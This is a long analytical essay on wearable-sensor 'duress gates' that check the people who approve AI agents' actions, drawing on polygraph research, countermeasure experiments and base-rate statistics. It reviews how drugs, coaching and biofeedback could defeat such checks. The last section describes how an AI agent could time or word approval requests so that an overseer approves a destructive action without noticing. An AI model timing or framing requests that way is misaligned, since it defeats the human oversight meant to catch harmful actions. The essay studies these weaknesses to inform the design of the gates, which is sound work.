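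Copying the polygraph's method wouldn't solve this. If the gate subtracted one reading from another taken a few minutes later, it would cancel out the effect of the coffee, but also the effect of the engineer's fear. Her captors have been in the house for an hour, so her fear affects both readings. Comparing readings across days would preserve the effect of her fear, along with the effects of everything else that has changed since the baseline.

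A designer could instead add questions. The software might ask "Is anyone forcing you to approve this?" and an equally unpleasant question about something else, then compare the responses. With a man reading the screen over her shoulder, the engineer would have to answer no, and the question might well affect her more than it would affect a free approver. This is probably the most promising idea to borrow from the polygraph, though it has practical problems. People respond less to a question they have heard many times, and an approver might hear this one every day. The test would also be slow, because skin responses take time to fade. Celniak and colleagues needed at least six minutes to show 24 pictures for this reason.

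A concealed information test for duress is even less practical. The National Research Council notes that an examiner can't use the format without specific knowledge of the event. The server has no information about what the men look like or what they have threatened to do, so it can't place a correct answer among the wrong ones. It also can't calculate its false alarm rate the way an examiner can for a concealed information test. The examiner only has to assume that an innocent person can't tell which answer is right, whereas the earlier estimate that LICET would refuse 28 per cent of calm sessions depends on how calm readings are distributed.

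### Where the gate has an advantage

A polygraph examiner usually meets the person once, but a gate can record an approver's physiological signals over weeks, which could correct for some individual differences. In two experiments by Waid and Orne in 1980, innocent people whose skin often responded for no apparent reason were more likely to fail, though a later government study found no such effect. A gate that had recorded an approver's usual rate of spontaneous responses could at least treat that rate as normal for her.

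Repeated measurement also helps, within limits. In the invented example, averaging many readings from one sitting would remove the moment-to-moment variation, but it would raise the gate's index only from 0.74 to 0.76, because the coffee affects every reading that day. Readings from many days would improve the baseline, but readings under duress can come only from the one evening when the engineer is a hostage.

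Polygraph examiners differ in how they phrase questions and in the emotional atmosphere they create, and their beliefs about a suspect may influence the result. Software would treat every approver the same way. However, an examiner in the same room as the approver would notice if someone was threatening the approver with a gun.

### The polygraph's problems that remain

Arousal can have many causes, which is as much a problem for the gate as for the polygraph, and the gate can add another. If it wrongly refused an approver last week in front of her manager, she may be more nervous this time, so one false alarm could make the next more likely.

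A baseline recorded at rest wouldn't reveal this nervousness. The National Research Council describes experiments in which members of stigmatised groups, including African Americans, showed a cardiovascular response to threat during a task but typically not at rest. It also mentions an unpublished set of polygraph tests in which truthful African Americans failed significantly more often than truthful white people. The evidence on polygraph tests is thin, and two published studies found no reliable difference. Still, an employer could not assume that a gate with personal baselines would be fair, and would need to measure false alarms for different groups during real approvals.

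Polygraph researchers often leave inconclusive results out of their accuracy figures. In the middle group of studies that Honts and colleagues examined, 18 per cent of innocent people and 10 per cent of guilty people had such results. An approval gate can't ignore these cases, because it has to allow or hold the action. Honts and colleagues describe an earlier estimate that 83 per cent of innocent people would face interrogation under the FBI's policy, which treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. A gate that held every approval with an inconclusive reading could have a false alarm rate far above the one its maker advertised.

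Weak proof of the truth is a problem for duress detection as well as for the polygraph. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 approvers act under duress and the gate catches 40 of them. Investigators follow up every alarm and confirm 36 of those cases. Nobody investigates the other 60 at the time, but 12 of the victims later come forward. The maker would then have 48 confirmed cases, 36 of them with an alarm, and could in good faith report a sensitivity of 75 per cent when the true figure was 40 per cent.

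The maker could also understate false alarms, as the Department of Defense researchers did. An approver asked about an alarm might mention a bad night's sleep or an argument. If the maker removed her case because it had an innocent explanation, the published false alarm rate would fall, but approvers would face just as many refusals. An honest test would require setting the rules for counting cases in advance and checking a random sample of approvals that raised no alarm as carefully as those that did.

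## Experiments on drugs and training that change polygraph results

The polygraph's median accuracy index of 0.86 comes from laboratory volunteers with no training in beating the test. A countermeasure is anything a person does on purpose to change the result of a physiological test, such as taking a tranquilliser or using a coached technique. Researchers have tried both on mock offenders, with mixed results. The experiments matter for an approval gate because the men in the hospital engineer's house want her to look calm.

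### Tranquillisers and beta-blockers

*Meprobamate Reduces Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception* (Waid, Orne and colleagues, 1981) reports the best-known case of a drug helping people avoid detection. In the experiment, 33 male students memorised six words and then denied knowing them, while 11 others memorised nothing. Of these 33, 11 took a small dose of the tranquilliser meprobamate, 11 took a placebo and 11 took nothing. Neither the students who took pills nor the examiner knew which pills contained the drug.

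The examiner went through 24 words twice, with one memorised word in every group of four. Scorers counted a lie as detected if the memorised word produced the largest skin response in its group, and classed anyone with at least five detections out of 12 as deceptive. Somebody responding at random would be classed as deceptive about 16 per cent of the time.

The test detected only 3 of the 11 deceivers on meprobamate, compared with 17 of the other 22, and it cleared all 11 innocent students. The examiner, a medical student, could not tell who had taken the tranquilliser, and the recordings showed no obvious sign of it either. Students on the drug responded to about as many of the memorised words as the others did, but their responses to those words were no stronger than their responses to words they had never learned.

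Eleven people are too few for a precise estimate. If the test catches 3 out of 11, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 61 per cent. The result also depends on the cut-off of five, because the groups did not differ significantly in the average number of lies detected. Waid and his co-authors reported whichever analysis best separated truthful from deceptive students, and choosing an analysis after seeing the data can exaggerate differences between small groups.

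Two later experiments found no such effect. In *Effects of Diazepam and Methylphenidate on the Electrodermal Detection of Guilty Knowledge*, Iacono, Boisvenu and Fleming (1984) showed 45 men a burglary filmed from the thief's point of view and asked them to imagine committing it. The men then took the tranquilliser diazepam, the stimulant methylphenidate or a placebo. A concealed information test correctly identified 13 of the 15 men on each drug and 11 of the 15 on the placebo. None of the 15 men who had watched an innocent film were wrongly classified as guilty, although three of their results were inconclusive.

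In *Use of Antianxiety Drugs as Countermeasures in the Detection of Guilty Knowledge* (1992), Iacono, Cerri and colleagues repeated the burglary experiment with 75 students and included meprobamate, this time alongside diazepam and the beta-blocker propranolol. None of the drugs affected the outcome. According to the National Research Council, the meprobamate dose was the same as in 1981, and the results showed no trend in the direction that Waid had reported.

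Iacono and his 1984 co-authors suggested that tranquillisers may help only when a person has little to lose and feels little anxiety. If so, the drugs would be less of a threat to an approval gate, because an overseer under duress has much to lose. But the stakes in their own experiment were hardly higher than in Waid's, since participants risked only a few dollars and an imagined career as a burglar. The type of test may matter more, since Waid's students had learned a list of words and Iacono's had to recognise details of a crime. Chance could also have produced much of Waid's 1981 result. The later experiments make an effect as large as Waid's unlikely, at least for details of a crime, but they could easily have missed a moderate one. With 15 people in each group, a fall from 13 caught to 9 would not have been statistically significant.

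A pilot study with the Israeli police again found the opposite. In *Effects of Beta Blocking Drugs on the Polygraph Detection Rate*, Elaad, Bonwitt and colleagues (1982) gave a beta-blocker to ten members of a hospital's cardiology staff and a placebo to ten others. An examiner then tried to pick out the participants' personal details, such as their fathers' names, from lists of alternatives. The beta-blocker group's pulse averaged 11 beats a minute lower, and the accuracy index was 0.79, compared with 0.90 for the placebo group.

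Surprisingly, the loss came from the skin responses, which beta-blockers should not affect directly. The drug may have acted on the brain instead, or the two groups may have differed from the start. The difference is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers pooled the responses of all ten people in each group. The 1992 experiment found no effect from a different beta-blocker.

The National Research Council concluded that the published evidence mostly suggests drugs have little or no effect on the concealed information test, but that it would be premature to rule out an effect. Researchers had tested few drugs and had not compared different doses of the same drug.

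### Why a drug could matter more at a gate

A drug that fails to defeat a concealed information test could still defeat an approval gate. If a drug halves all of a thief's responses, the correct answer still produces the largest one, so the test still works. But a gate depends on the size of the response. In the earlier invented example, where fear gave the gate an accuracy index of 0.74, a drug that halved the effect of fear would reduce the index to 0.62.

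A tranquilliser might also leave a thief's recognition of the crime details intact while reducing the fear that a gate needs to detect.

A gate might also fail to detect the drug. In the 1984 experiment, the examiner, who sat in the same room as the volunteers, judged nine of them to be definitely on a drug, and six of those had taken diazepam. But a gate has only the recordings, and these showed no significant difference between the diazepam and placebo groups, whose heart rates both averaged 69 beats per minute. LICET's drug rules do not cover sedatives.

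### Training

Training has had a clearer effect than drugs. For *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994) recruited 120 people from the general community for a mock crime, in which 20 were innocent and 100 were guilty. They trained 80 of the guilty people in either a physical or a mental technique. About half of those trained beat the comparison question test, and the two kinds of technique worked equally well. The strongest effects were in the cardiovascular measures.

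In a mock-crime experiment with 40 people, Honts, Devitt and colleagues (1996) found that training also reduced the accuracy of the concealed information test (*Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*). The physical technique worked better than the mental one in this experiment.

People who improvise countermeasures do much worse than people trained to use them. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception* (Honts, Raskin and colleagues, 1988) examined 65 people from four mock-crime experiments. Sixty per cent of the guilty had tried countermeasures of their own, with no detectable effect on the outcome.

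Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*, ran a larger experiment with 192 people, half of whom had stolen an envelope. Of the 96 thieves, 86 tried to influence the test, and as in the earlier experiment, it did not help them. Forty-four of the 96 innocent people also tried to influence it. Their scores averaged −3.9, where a negative score points towards deception, compared with +4.6 for innocent people who did not try. Their efforts may have caused the difference, but the most nervous people may also have been the most likely to try.

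Information alone may not be enough either. Honts, Amato and Gordon describe a 1986 experiment by Rovner in which volunteers learned in detail how the test worked and how people might beat it, but received no coaching. The information made no difference. The training that did work was very short, according to the National Research Council.

The National Research Council concluded that people can consciously alter every signal the polygraph records, and that it had enough evidence to worry that they can learn to do so successfully. It was most concerned about adversaries with strong incentives and plenty of resources. It did not estimate how often they would succeed, because most of the supporting research came from Honts and his collaborators and all of it involved mock crimes. The council found no research on people who were both highly motivated and extensively trained.

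The success rate of about half doesn't carry over to an approval gate. Most physical techniques that researchers have studied add arousal at particular moments, which distorts the comparison between questions. At a gate, extra arousal would move the approver further from her calm baseline and make a refusal more likely. To pass, she would have to reduce her response to the threat. The National Research Council notes that many people believe such suppression doesn't work, but found no reported investigations of it. The training experiments show that people can deliberately influence these signals, but not that a frightened person can make herself look calm.

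### Can examiners spot countermeasures?

Polygraph examiners often say they can see when someone is trying to manipulate the test. The best evidence that such attempts can be detected comes from motion sensors, not examiners' judgement. Stephenson and Barry (1988), in *Use of a Motion Chair in the Detection of Physical Countermeasures*, had 12 trainee examiners make deliberate movements during tests. The examiner noticed 9 per cent of the 33 movements that could be scored, a second observer noticed 36 per cent, and a chair with a pressure sensor registered 85 per cent. The 85 per cent figure measures only sensitivity, so a chair that also registered every innocent fidget would score highly too.

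Ogilvie and Dutton (2008), in *Improving the Detection of Physical Countermeasures With Chair Sensors*, partly answer that concern. Examiners who saw data from the chair sensors detected physical countermeasures significantly better, and became no more suspicious of people who had not been told to use any. Without the sensor data, the examiners did no better than chance.

In another test of unaided detection, Honts, Amato and Gordon asked three instructors from the US Defense Department's polygraph school to judge who had used countermeasures. The instructors' ratings had essentially no correlation with what people had done, and almost half of their accusations were against innocent people.

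Examiners also disagree about whether people in real cases used countermeasures. Goodson, Honts and colleagues (2014), in *Pre-test Breathing Instructions Increase Perceptions of Respiratory Countermeasures*, had 13 experienced Texas examiners review 60 tests of police applicants. Their agreement on suspected countermeasures was 0.34, while researchers usually want at least 0.8 for important decisions. In half of the tests, the original examiner had told the applicant to breathe normally, an instruction meant to prevent manipulation. It made applicants look more suspicious. The reviewers suspected countermeasures in 34 per cent of their judgements of those tests, compared with 23 per cent for the other tests.

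The reply is therefore reasonable for physical countermeasures when the right sensors are present. The National Research Council found no evidence that examiners can detect mental countermeasures. An approver at home has no chair fitted with sensors. Her watch can record the movements of one wrist, but not whether she moved to influence the reading, to reach for a mug or because her hands were shaking.

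### When the approver wants to fail, and when she wants to pass

Someone who takes a polygraph test about a theft wants to pass, whether guilty or innocent, but the engineer might want to fail. If she thinks an alarm would bring help before her captors noticed, she has no reason to hide her fear and might try to increase it. Increasing arousal is probably easier than suppressing it, so a gate might detect her duress more often than the polygraph experiments suggest. But her captors would soon find out if the server refused the request, and they might blame her.

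She may want the approval to go through as much as her captors do, because her husband and children are upstairs. She would then be more like the guilty volunteers, but with far more to lose. The experiments on untrained people suggest that improvised efforts to beat the test would help her little. Knowing that a refusal could get someone killed might also frighten her more, making her duress easier for the gate to detect.

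A blackmailed approver may have her own reason to want to pass, since an alarm could lead investigators to her secret. She may also have months to practise, and she would learn after every attempt whether she had passed the gate. Polygraph subjects normally can't watch their own charts during a test, but many watches display the wearer's heart rate. The National Research Council mentions biofeedback, learning to control a bodily response by watching a measurement of it, as a possible countermeasure that researchers had yet to examine. The research lacks motivated, practised subjects, and a person under long-term blackmail could come closer to being one than any volunteer has.

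The person making the threat can also influence the result by coaching the approver, supplying a drug, or delaying the approval until her first shock has passed. In an ordinary polygraph test, a guilty subject usually has to prepare alone, and the examiner decides when the test begins.

Polygraph research gives some support to the idea that waiting helps a coercer. In the 1984 burglary experiment, skin responses to the crime details shrank with each question, and after the fifth they were about as large as responses to the wrong answers. That happened within one short test about an imaginary crime, so we can't infer from it how quickly fear of an armed man fades. Iacono and his co-authors expected real guilt to produce stronger, longer-lasting responses. But a coercer who relies on a threat made weeks earlier may not have to wait.

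### Approvers who take medicine

These experiments also leave out many people who would have to use a gate. Honts, Amato and Gordon excluded anyone taking prescription medicine for high blood pressure, a heart condition or a psychological disorder. In the 1984 experiment, a physician screened the volunteers, who were asked to avoid drugs and alcohol for 12 hours before the test. An employer can't choose its approvers this way, and any large group of them is likely to include people who take beta-blockers, antidepressants or stimulants. An error rate measured in unmedicated volunteers may be wrong for them.

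Medicine can cause both false alarms and missed duress. In the 1984 experiment, heart rate averaged 77 in the stimulant group and 69 in the placebo group. The difference could be due to chance, but if the drug caused it, an approver who started taking a stimulant after recording her baseline could look aroused when she was calm. A new baseline would correct for that, but it wouldn't restore a fear response that a daily tranquilliser had weakened. For some patients, the gate might therefore raise few false alarms but miss most duress.

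If a designer treats signs of a drug as suspicious, the system will keep refusing approvers who take that drug as medicine. If the designer instead exempts anyone with a prescription, a coercer can threaten someone who has one, or make the approver take a drug she already uses. The employer would also need to know which employees take heart or psychiatric medicine, and many of them would reasonably prefer to keep that private. A blood test might identify a drug, but it wouldn't show why the approver had taken it, and it would be far too slow for a routine approval.

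### Whether more signals would help

Designers often respond to countermeasures by adding sensors. This helps if the signals provide separate evidence and if one drug or technique can't change them all. Suppose a threat shifts each of *k* signals by one standard deviation, and every pair of signals has a correlation of *ρ* in both calm and threatened people. The best combination of the signals then separates the two groups by

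*d* = √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*))

standard deviations. The table converts this into an accuracy index.

| | One signal | Five signals | Unlimited signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand sensors could not raise the index above 0.84, because they would mostly repeat the same information. Real signals don't all respond equally, and some combinations would do better. But a designer has to measure the correlations before claiming that a fifth sensor adds much protection.

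Even statistically independent signals can share a weakness. If a sedative halves the effect of fear on all five uncorrelated signals, the index falls from 0.94 to 0.79, which is only slightly better than the index for one signal without the drug.

In the Israeli pilot study, extra signals partly offset the effect of a beta-blocker. Skin responses alone had an index of 0.85 in the placebo group and 0.73 in the beta-blocker group. When examiners also saw breathing and cardiovascular recordings, the index for the beta-blocker group rose to 0.79, which made up less than half of the loss. The drug didn't significantly affect detection from breathing. But breathing is the polygraph signal that people can most easily control on purpose, so a signal that a drug doesn't affect may still be a poor defence against a trained person.

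New kinds of sensors may have the same problem. The National Research Council considered other measures of autonomic activity, including how forcefully the heart contracts, and noted that they also respond to many social and psychological influences. Those influences could cause false alarms or give people another way to manipulate the test.

A manufacturer could safely test whether coaching helps people hide stress from the gate. It could coach a random half of a group of volunteers, make them all anxious with a mock interview, and pay those who pass the gate. Honts, Raskin and Kircher compared trained and untrained people in much the same way. The experiment wouldn't measure how often the gate detects real duress. But if the coached volunteers passed much more often than the others, the manufacturer would know not to rely on a sensitivity measured in people who had no reason to hide their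 stress.

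## Why most duress alarms would be false

Suppose the hospital group's security officer gets an alert that the engineer may be under duress. The engineer could be a hostage or could just have slept badly. How seriously the officer should take the alert depends partly on the detector's error rates, but even more on how often people approve something under duress, which better sensors can't change.

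### From error rates to odds

Bayes' theorem combines the error rates with the base rate. With P for probability and a vertical bar for "given",

P(duress | alarm) = sensitivity × P(duress) / P(alarm)

P(free | alarm) = false alarm rate × P(free) / P(alarm)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(alarm) and leaves

odds of duress after an alarm = odds before it × (sensitivity / false alarm rate)

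The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the alarm is to go off for a threatened approver than for an unthreatened one. Odds of *x* to 1 correspond to a positive predictive value of *x* / (1 + *x*).

The hypothetical detector has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, so an alarm multiplies the odds of duress by 8, its likelihood ratio. If 1 approval in 10 is made under duress, an alarm raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, a probability of 47 per cent, which matches the count in the table. If 1 approval in 1,000 is made under duress, an alarm raises the odds to only 8 to 999, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real.

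### Ten spies, and ten coerced approvals

A hypothetical example from the National Research Council shows how a low base rate can make most alarms false. The Council imagined screening 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, using a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. It expected real polygraph tests to be less accurate.

| | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
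|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Threshold set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the threshold that catches most spies, only 8 of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, about 1 in 200. Even with the stricter threshold, 39 of the 41 people who fail are innocent.

The same polygraph can be useful to a detective. In another of the National Research Council's examples, a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 catches half of the guilty. If half of the people tested are guilty, 81 per cent of those who fail are guilty, compared with about 0.4 per cent if 1 in 1,000 of the people tested is guilty. Across the range of values the Council examined, the base rate affected this percentage more than the threshold or the test's accuracy did.

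Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 approvals are made under threat, a rate chosen to match the spy example. The table uses the error rates from Gupta and Gao's best skin conductance result, from the Fitbit software in daily life, and from the estimate that LICET would refuse about 28 per cent of calm sessions. LICET's sensitivity has not been measured, so the table uses a generous figure of 100 per cent.

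| | Duress cases caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance key | 9.7 | 220 | 4.2% | 44 |
| Fitbit software | 4.7 | 899 | 0.5% | 5 |
| LICET, if it caught every case | 10 | about 2,820 | 0.4% | 3.5 |

The skin conductance figures are probably too good, since Gupta and Gao measured them in a single sitting. The Fitbit row in the table is good only for an order of magnitude, because Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues calculated their rates per minute, not per approval. False alarms probably come in runs of several minutes, so 899 of them in 10,000 minutes may represent far fewer separate episodes, and a gate that used data from several minutes before each approval could have a higher or lower rate than the one in the table.

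For an alarm to be as likely true as false at this base rate, the likelihood ratio would have to be 999. For an officer to be 90 per cent sure that an alarm was true, it would have to be about 9,000. The ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false alarm rate, so even a detector that caught every threatened approver would reach 999 only if it flagged no more than about 1 in 1,000 free approvals. A detector that caught half of them could flag no more than about 1 in 2,000. The 2.2 per cent false alarm rate from Gupta and Gao's office is more than 20 times too high even for a detector that catches every threatened approver.

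#### A perfect stress detector

More accurate detection of stress would not be enough to prevent false alarms, because ordinary stress is much more common than duress. *Using consumer-wearable technology for remote assessment of physiological response to stress* (Pakhomov, Thuras and colleagues, 2020) reports on 18 Minnesota students with exams coming up. Six times a day, about two hours apart, the students received a survey on whether anything stressful had happened since the last one. They reported a stressful event in 9.7 per cent of the 747 surveys they completed, usually caused by exams or other work.

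Even a detector that recognised stress perfectly would raise mostly false alarms about duress. If each of the students' stressful events lasted 20 minutes, they were under stress about 1.5 per cent of the time. Suppose people stressed as often as the students gave 10,000 approvals, 10 of them under duress. The detector would flag those 10 and about 147 others given under ordinary stress, so 6 per cent of its alarms would be real. The 20 minutes is a guess, and students in exam season may be more stressed than most approvers. But people in charge of hospital backups have deadlines too, and some will find the approval itself stressful.

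#### What the approver would notice

Suppose the engineer approves 20 actions a day, all freely, and each has a 2.2 per cent chance of causing a false alarm. If the readings are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a day is

1 − 0.978²⁰ = 0.36

so she sets off an alarm on about 36 per cent of days. At the Fitbit software's false alarm rate of 9 per cent, the figure is 85 per cent. Readings from one day are not really independent, so her alarms would bunch together: more days with none, and some days when the gate refuses her again and again. The average stays the same, at about 110 false alarms in a working year of 250 days.

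### How common is duress?

A rate of 1 in 1,000 is surely far too high for coercion by violent criminals. The engineer gives about 5,000 approvals a year, so criminals would have to coerce her five times a year.

There seem to be no published counts of coerced approvals of AI agents' actions. The closest comparison is payments, and Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, has figures for both fraud and total volume. Silverguard's *Estudo Golpes com Pix* (2024), a study of Pix scams, reports, citing the central bank, that fraud affects less than 0.01 per cent of transactions. If that figure includes payments made under threat, reported cases of these make up fewer than 1 in 10,000 transactions, and probably far fewer, because most Pix fraud works by deception.

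Unreported cases can't close the gap. Brazilians made 42.9 billion Pix payments in the second half of 2025, according to the financial news site Monitor do Mercado. If 1 in 1,000 had been coerced, there would have been about 43 million coerced payments in six months, or one for every five people in the country. Many Pix payments are too small to be worth threatening someone over, so the rate of coercion among large transfers must be higher than the overall rate.

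Cryptocurrency is a better match for an approval gate in one respect, since one person can often send a very large sum irreversibly. The security company CertiK counts "wrench attacks", in which criminals use violence or threats to get at someone's digital assets. Its *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) lists 52 verified attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026, compared with 39 in the same period of 2025. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* lists 72 for the whole of 2025, 75 per cent more than in 2024.

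These are minimum figures. CertiK includes only public cases that it can verify, and it found 33 in France in the first half of 2026, while the French interior minister gave a figure of 77. Many victims never report an attack, for fear of retaliation or of the tax authorities. CertiK also doesn't give the total number of transfers, which is needed to calculate the share that were coerced. But suppose the true worldwide total was 100 times the verified one, or 5,200 attacks, with one coerced transfer each. Those would make up 1 in 1,000 transfers only if there were fewer than 30,000 cryptocurrency transfers a day worldwide, and the Bitcoin network alone handles several hundred thousand a day.

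Robbery at cash machines is a much older crime, but the data on it are worse. Police Magazine reports that nobody knows how many of these robberies happen in the United States, because the FBI does not require police forces to count them. When the Federal Trade Commission (2010) studied emergency PINs and alarm buttons for cash machines, it expected some false alarms but could not determine how many.

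Duress could be more common at an approval gate than in these figures, for two reasons. First, criminals look for valuable targets. CertiK's cases averaged about $2.4 million in losses and demands, so someone who controls something that valuable runs a much higher risk than a typical payer. Second, duress also includes a manager saying "approve this or you're fired". Crime statistics don't record such threats, and in a bad workplace an approver might well face them several times a year. But a sensor could easily miss a threat that has become familiar.

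The base rate of duress is unknown and could differ by a factor of thousands between gates. If it were 1 in 100,000, the skin conductance key would produce nearly 2,300 false alarms for every real one.

### Do high stakes justify the false alarms?

The gate could still be justified despite this many false alarms. If a coerced approval would destroy a hospital's records, it may be worth checking 200 false alarms to stop one. Let *L* be the loss from a coerced approval and *C* the loss from holding and checking one given freely. If checks always uncover duress, an alarm is worth checking whenever the odds of duress are greater than *C* / *L*.

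Say a check costs $200 in staff time and delay. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the Fitbit software gives about 191 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm is worth checking if the potential loss exceeds about $38,000. Losing the backups could easily cost more than that.

The same reasoning applies to approvals that set off no alarm. The Fitbit software would miss 5.3 of the 10 duress cases, so about 1 in 1,700 of the approvals it passes would be made under duress. If the potential loss exceeds about $343,000, those approvals are worth checking too. The hospital group should then check every backup deletion, and the watch makes no difference. The software is useful only for losses between the two thresholds. A detector as good as Gupta and Gao's best result would be useful over a much wider range, from about $4,500 to about $6 million.

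Higher stakes therefore justify more checking, but above a certain point the sensor is no longer worth using. If duress is rarer than 1 in 1,000, all these dollar figures rise in proportion.

A false alarm can also do much more harm than wasting staff time. If an agent asks to correct a patient's medication dose and the gate holds the request because the doctor is tense, the delay could hurt the patient. For polygraph screening, the National Research Council thought it unwise to trust calculations that put such different consequences on a single scale. The dollar sums above have the same weakness, although the argument about unflagged approvals doesn't depend on their exact values.

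### Testing the same body twice

Doctors screen for cancer with cheap, imperfect tests and then order a biopsy for the people who test positive. A gate could likewise respond to an alarm with a second test. If the two tests' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two tests as good as Gupta and Gao's would have a combined ratio of about 1,900. Among the 10,000 approvals, the second test would also flag only about 5 of the 220 false alarms, while both tests would flag 9.4 of the 10 duress cases. About two in three of the remaining alarms would then be real.

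Errors in a second reading taken ten minutes later would not be independent of errors in the first, because whatever caused the false alarm is usually still there. The effects of a fever, a strong coffee or an argument with a colleague last longer than ten minutes. The Fitbit software analyses 31 minutes of data at a time, so two readings taken ten minutes apart share 21 minutes of data. Pereira's draft compares every reading with the same stored baseline. If the approver recorded that baseline during an unusually relaxed week, she will look abnormal in every retest until she records a new one.

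The invented figures from the comparison with the polygraph show how much this matters. There, calm readings varied from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 and from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between two readings on the same day is then

1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

If the readings are normally distributed and the threshold flags 2.2 per cent of calm readings, about 43 per cent of the people who set off a false alarm will set off another on the retest, compared with 2.2 per cent if the tests were independent. The retest would therefore leave about 95 of the 220 false alarms instead of 5, and about one in eleven of the remaining alarms would be real.

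Requiring two alarms in a row would also catch fewer real cases, only 22 per cent of threatened approvers if the Fitbit software's errors were independent.

A useful follow-up to an alarm has to draw on evidence other than the approver's physiological signals. The National Research Council found no more accurate test that could follow a failed polygraph, so it recommended that a failed screening test should at most trigger a detailed investigation. An employer has somewhat better options, because duress leaves evidence outside the person, such as strangers in the approver's home. But the employer then relies mostly on the follow-up to tell a hostage from a tired engineer.

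### Testing only the riskiest approvals

Targeting is the most promising reply because it raises the base rate. Suppose a company uses the gate only for large transfers to new recipients, requested late at night, and that 1 in 50 of these involves duress (another invented figure). An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 44 would then be real 47 per cent of the time, which is good enough to act on. An alarm from the Fitbit software would be real about 10 per cent of the time.

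Checking for duress only when an overseer approves the most destructive actions would produce fewer false alarms, but each alarm would be more credible only if threats were also more common for those approvals. The same problem arose with polygraph tests after the FBI agent Robert Hanssen was exposed as a spy. A commission under the former FBI director William Webster recommended testing only staff who could do the most damage, and claimed that this would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council pointed out that it would reduce the number of false positives but not the chance that any particular positive was false. Someone with access to important secrets is not necessarily more likely to be a spy.

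A company needs other evidence, such as an unusual hour or a new recipient, to find approvals with a 1 in 50 chance of duress. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 multiplies the odds by about 20, roughly four times as much as an alarm from the Fitbit software does. The company could act on the hour and the recipient without monitoring anyone's physiological signals.

Targeting may also make the detector less accurate, because people tend to be more nervous about a large, irreversible transfer at night than about a routine approval in the morning. If that nervousness doubled the false alarm rate to 4.4 per cent, the chance that an alarm was real would fall from 47 to 31 per cent.

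### The people who answer the alarms

If a detector has a false alarm rate of 2.2 per cent and one approval in a million at a company is made under duress, there will be about 22,000 false alarms for each real case. A security officer who handles ten alarms every working day would take almost nine years to work through that many, and by then would reasonably have stopped expecting a real one. When the real alarm comes, the officer will probably phone the engineer, hear her say that everything is fine, and release the approval, because that has been the right decision every time before.

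At the US Department of Energy, as the National Research Council understood the process, further investigation after a failed polygraph screening test almost always cleared the employee, unless the employee had admitted something during the test. At the CIA, according to Webster's commission, several hundred polygraph cases were at one point unresolved. The officers were in effect suspended, some for years, with "a devastating effect on morale".

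An organisation can avoid most false alarms by raising the threshold until alarms of any kind are rare, and several American agencies appear to have done so. One set of figures covers 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph tests by the Department of Defense, in which only 290 people (3 per cent) showed significant responses or provided substantive information. The Council inferred that most serious spies would pass a test that so few people fail. It thought Hanssen would probably have passed even if the FBI had tested him three times in his 15 years of spying.

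The Council's main worry about these lenient thresholds was that officials in several agencies believed a pass cleared someone of suspicion. In its table, the stricter threshold passes 9,959 people, 8 of them spies. Passing therefore lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245, which is hardly any reassurance. A duress gate with a threshold its users can tolerate would have the same problem.

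## Whether an AI agent could time or induce approvals

The agent that asks for an approval could also corrupt it, just as outsiders like the men in the engineer's house could. Suppose nobody has broken in and the engineer is at home on an ordinary evening. The agent has sent her 60 requests since lunch, all of them sensible, but the next one would erase the only good copy of the backups. She glances at it, approves it and goes back to making dinner. Her heart and skin signals are normal for her at that hour, so the gate lets the approval through.

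Her case fits a more general argument:

1. The gate tests the approver's bodily state, not her reasons for approving.
2. The agent often chooses when to ask and how to describe the action.
3. Some badly founded approvals leave the body calm.

If all three are true, passing the gate does not show that an approval is sound. A designer who claims only to detect duress can accept this. It is harder to accept for Pereira, who wants to verify "genuinely free, conscious, and cognitively competent intent", because someone who has not taken in what she is approving has no such intent.

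### How far the premises hold

LICET is designed to test only the approver's state, so with the same readings it would treat deleting a temporary file and deleting every backup alike. A designer could add a question to check whether the approver has understood the request, but then the answer would be the evidence of understanding, and the sensor would add nothing to it.

The agent's control over the request varies by system. In LICET, the agent starts every request, writes the description and chooses how long the recording lasts, subject to a minimum. Pereira recommends rejecting requests whose timestamp is off by more than a minute. This stops an agent from reusing an old request, but the agent can still wait for a convenient moment to make a new one. Other gates apply a fixed rule, such as requiring approval before any deletion. The agent then has to ask, but it can often choose which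 part of a task to do first, and therefore when the request arrives. Agents also ask on their own initiative, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which they did so more often as tasks got more complex.

Descriptions can be poor without any intent to mislead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had chosen automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

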